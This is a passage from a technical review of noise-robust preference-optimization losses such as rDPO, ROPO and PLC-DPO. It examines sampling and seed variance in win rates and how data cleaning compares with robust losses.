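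For a given model, when M is positive, the cDPO loss is lowest at ε = 0, and the rDPO loss falls without limit as ε approaches ½. Neither value of ε measures how many labels are wrong.

The mixture likelihood works better because it gives a valid probability for the labels in the dataset at any ε. Suppose a model gives one order a probability of 0.95 on pairs where held-out labels favour that order 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.64 at ε = 0 and 0.50 at ε = 0.17, where the mixture also predicts that 80% of labels favour that order. Tuning on the held-out labels would therefore select 0.17, but it would select the same value if every label were correct and the model were merely overconfident. The value might still be useful as a tuning parameter, but it can't serve as an estimate of the flip rate.

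Developers can also tune ε as they tune β, choosing the value with the best win rate on prompts set aside for tuning. This needs a judge but no clean labels, and it measures what the developer cares about. However, trying four values of ε with six values of β and four learning rates takes 96 runs, compared with 24 for DPO. A smaller random search would also work, as long as every loss had the same number of runs and the final test used new prompts.

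### Prompts, seeds and judges

Even a well-tuned comparison needs enough prompts. If a model's true win rate is w, the standard error of a win rate measured on n prompts is about

√( w(1 − w) / n )

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5.6 points for the 80 Vicuna prompts, 3.5 for 200 prompts, 1.8 for the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 for 2,000 prompts. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a win rate of 60% on Vicuna is compatible with no difference. Averages that give Vicuna the same weight as much larger test sets retain much of this error. In the ablation of PLC-DPO, for instance, removing the tie state lowers the four-benchmark average by 1.4 points, which is within that average's sampling error.

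More prompts do not remove the variation between training runs. Cho and colleagues trained three losses on UltraFeedback as released with three random seeds each, and compared every model with the DPO model from one of those seeds. The table gives the mean win rate and the standard deviation across seeds:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback prompts | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
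| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

DPO averages less than 50% because the reference run was unusually good. If the DPO row counts that run as a 50% tie with itself, the other two DPO runs, trained with the same loss, data and settings, averaged about 45% against it on the UltraFeedback prompts and 37% on Vicuna. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the standard deviation between DPO runs is almost three times the sampling error.

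PLC-DPO and ROPO still clearly beat DPO. On the UltraFeedback prompts, PLC-DPO scores 7.9 points higher than DPO, with a standard error of about 2. The results don't show whether PLC-DPO or ROPO is better, since ROPO leads on the UltraFeedback prompts and PLC-DPO leads on the other two sets, each time by less than two standard errors.

It is clearer that PLC-DPO helps than by how much. In the main comparison, its default setting averages 65.7% on these three benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B. In the 24-run check of its parameters, Cho and colleagues report 58.3% for the same model, benchmarks and setting. The average across the three seeds is 60.2%. A typical lead of 8 to 10 points is therefore more plausible than the 16 points in the main comparison.

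Xu and colleagues report five runs for each accuracy, but they describe each run as a new random draw of 1,000 test pairs. The five samples overlap heavily because they come from only about 1,400 pairs, and redrawing test pairs doesn't measure how much the results would change if the model were trained again. On UltraFeedback as released, FA-DPO's accuracy is 2.3 points higher than ROPO's, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points.

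Their DPO results suggest large variation between runs. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate was 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 64.7% with 30% flipped. More wrong labels should not improve a model by 8 points, and sampling error from 1,000 prompts is very unlikely to explain the jump. They also refitted the flipping rule for each rate, which could have contributed.

Judges add their own error. In the check with Claude Sonnet 4.6, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO was only 1.9 standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.0 on Vicuna. Together, these results make it unlikely that the lead between these two models is due to chance. When Claude scored each AlpacaEval 2 answer from 1 to 10, PLC-DPO averaged 5.80, ROPO 5.79 and DPO 5.59. The check did not include RSO, so it is unknown whether Claude would also prefer RSO's answers to DPO's.

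### Thirteen ways to clean the data

Better data may help more than a better loss. Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, tests 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and two other datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods ask GPT-4o which response is better. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or taken from a committee of six outside models. The rest use rules of thumb, such as keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. After cleaning, the researchers train Llama-3-8B with DPO, and a separate reward model scores its answers:

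| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 |
| Flip those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 |
| Remove pairs that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Flip those pairs | 6.84 | 4.02 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 |
| Flip those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 |
| Keep the 6,000 prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 |

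Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, the improvement was large and appeared with all five base models that Yeh and Li tried. On UltraFeedback, it was small. Only 3 of the 13 methods raised the average reward there, and the best one helped three of the five base models and slightly hurt the other two. When a different reward model, QRM, scored the answers, every method did worse on UltraFeedback than no cleaning.

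Yeh and Li also report a 65% "win–tie rate" for the committee method on UltraFeedback. This is less impressive than it looks because the rate counts ties as full wins. If 30% of the comparisons were ties and the two models split the rest evenly, the rate would still be 65%.

Removing doubtful pairs beat flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets, which counts against losses that reverse labels. One exception was on HH-RLHF, where flipping the pairs that all six models rejected did better than removing them. Yeh and colleagues found mostly plain mistakes among such unanimously rejected pairs. Reversing a label seems to need very strong evidence, much stronger than PLC-DPO's flip share provides for most pairs.

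The improvement on HH-RLHF may not come only from better labels. Selecting 6,000 prompts by their tags raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72, although this method ignores the labels and discards about 96% of the pairs. Each model makes one pass through its data, so a model trained on the smaller set also trains for far fewer steps. That alone could help, because Cho and colleagues found that every loss eventually makes the model worse on HH-RLHF. Removing the same number of pairs at random would test this, but the benchmark has no such control.

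Cleaning also changes the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. Yeh and Li first train each model to imitate the chosen responses in its own version of the dataset. Removing a pair with a bad chosen response improves the examples the model imitates, and flipping a pair changes which response it imitates. A model could gain from this even if the corrected preferences had no effect during DPO. To isolate the effect on DPO, training on every version of the dataset would have to start from the same SFT model.

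The benchmark used one learning rate and one β and reports no variation between seeds, so some results are hard to trust. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee rejected lowered the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing all pairs that a majority rejected, including those, raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. Both effects could be real, but an unstable training run is a simpler explanation for at least one of them.

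### Cleaning with other losses

Yeh and Li repeated the committee method with eight losses, including an rDPO they describe as designed to be robust to noise. Removing the pairs it rejected raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of loss and dataset. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the reward rose with every loss, though sometimes by a tiny amount.

If rDPO already corrected for bad labels, removing them should help it less than it helps DPO. The gains are in fact almost the same:

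| Loss | HH-RLHF, uncleaned | HH-RLHF, cleaned | UltraFeedback, uncleaned | UltraFeedback, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| IPO | 5.57 | 6.50 | 3.42 | 3.72 |
| rDPO | 4.24 | 5.39 | 3.66 | 3.79 |

In Yeh and Li's experiments, plain DPO on uncleaned data scored higher than rDPO on cleaned data on all four datasets. This is the clearest evidence that data matter more than a uniform correction, though it has the usual weakness that all the losses shared the same settings, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.1. That choice may have hurt rDPO most. Yeh and Li did not test an instance-aware loss.

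### The case against tuning and cleaning as the whole explanation

Defenders of instance-aware losses can reply that cleaning uses information from outside the dataset. The committee consists of six strong reward models trained on other preference data, while FA-DPO and PLC-DPO use only the dataset's own labels and the model being trained. Someone working in a language or specialist field with no good reward model could still use an instance-aware loss, but could not clean the data this way.

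Where reward models exist, computing requirements are a weak objection to using them. Yeh and Li estimate that the committee needs less than six hours on four H200 GPUs to check HH-RLHF, and that GPT-4o would cost about $350. PLC-DPO added no training time in a test of 110 steps, taking 377 seconds compared with 378 for DPO.

The three-seed results are also evidence against luck as the whole explanation, since PLC-DPO and ROPO both beat DPO by several standard errors on UltraFeedback as released. However, that comparison used only one DPO setting. Cho and colleagues tested one simple alternative, a version of DPO that only rescales the margin. With their smallest model, it had an average win rate of 51.2% against standard DPO on four benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for PLC-DPO. Rescaling alone therefore does not reproduce the gain, but tuning DPO's learning rate and stopping point still might.
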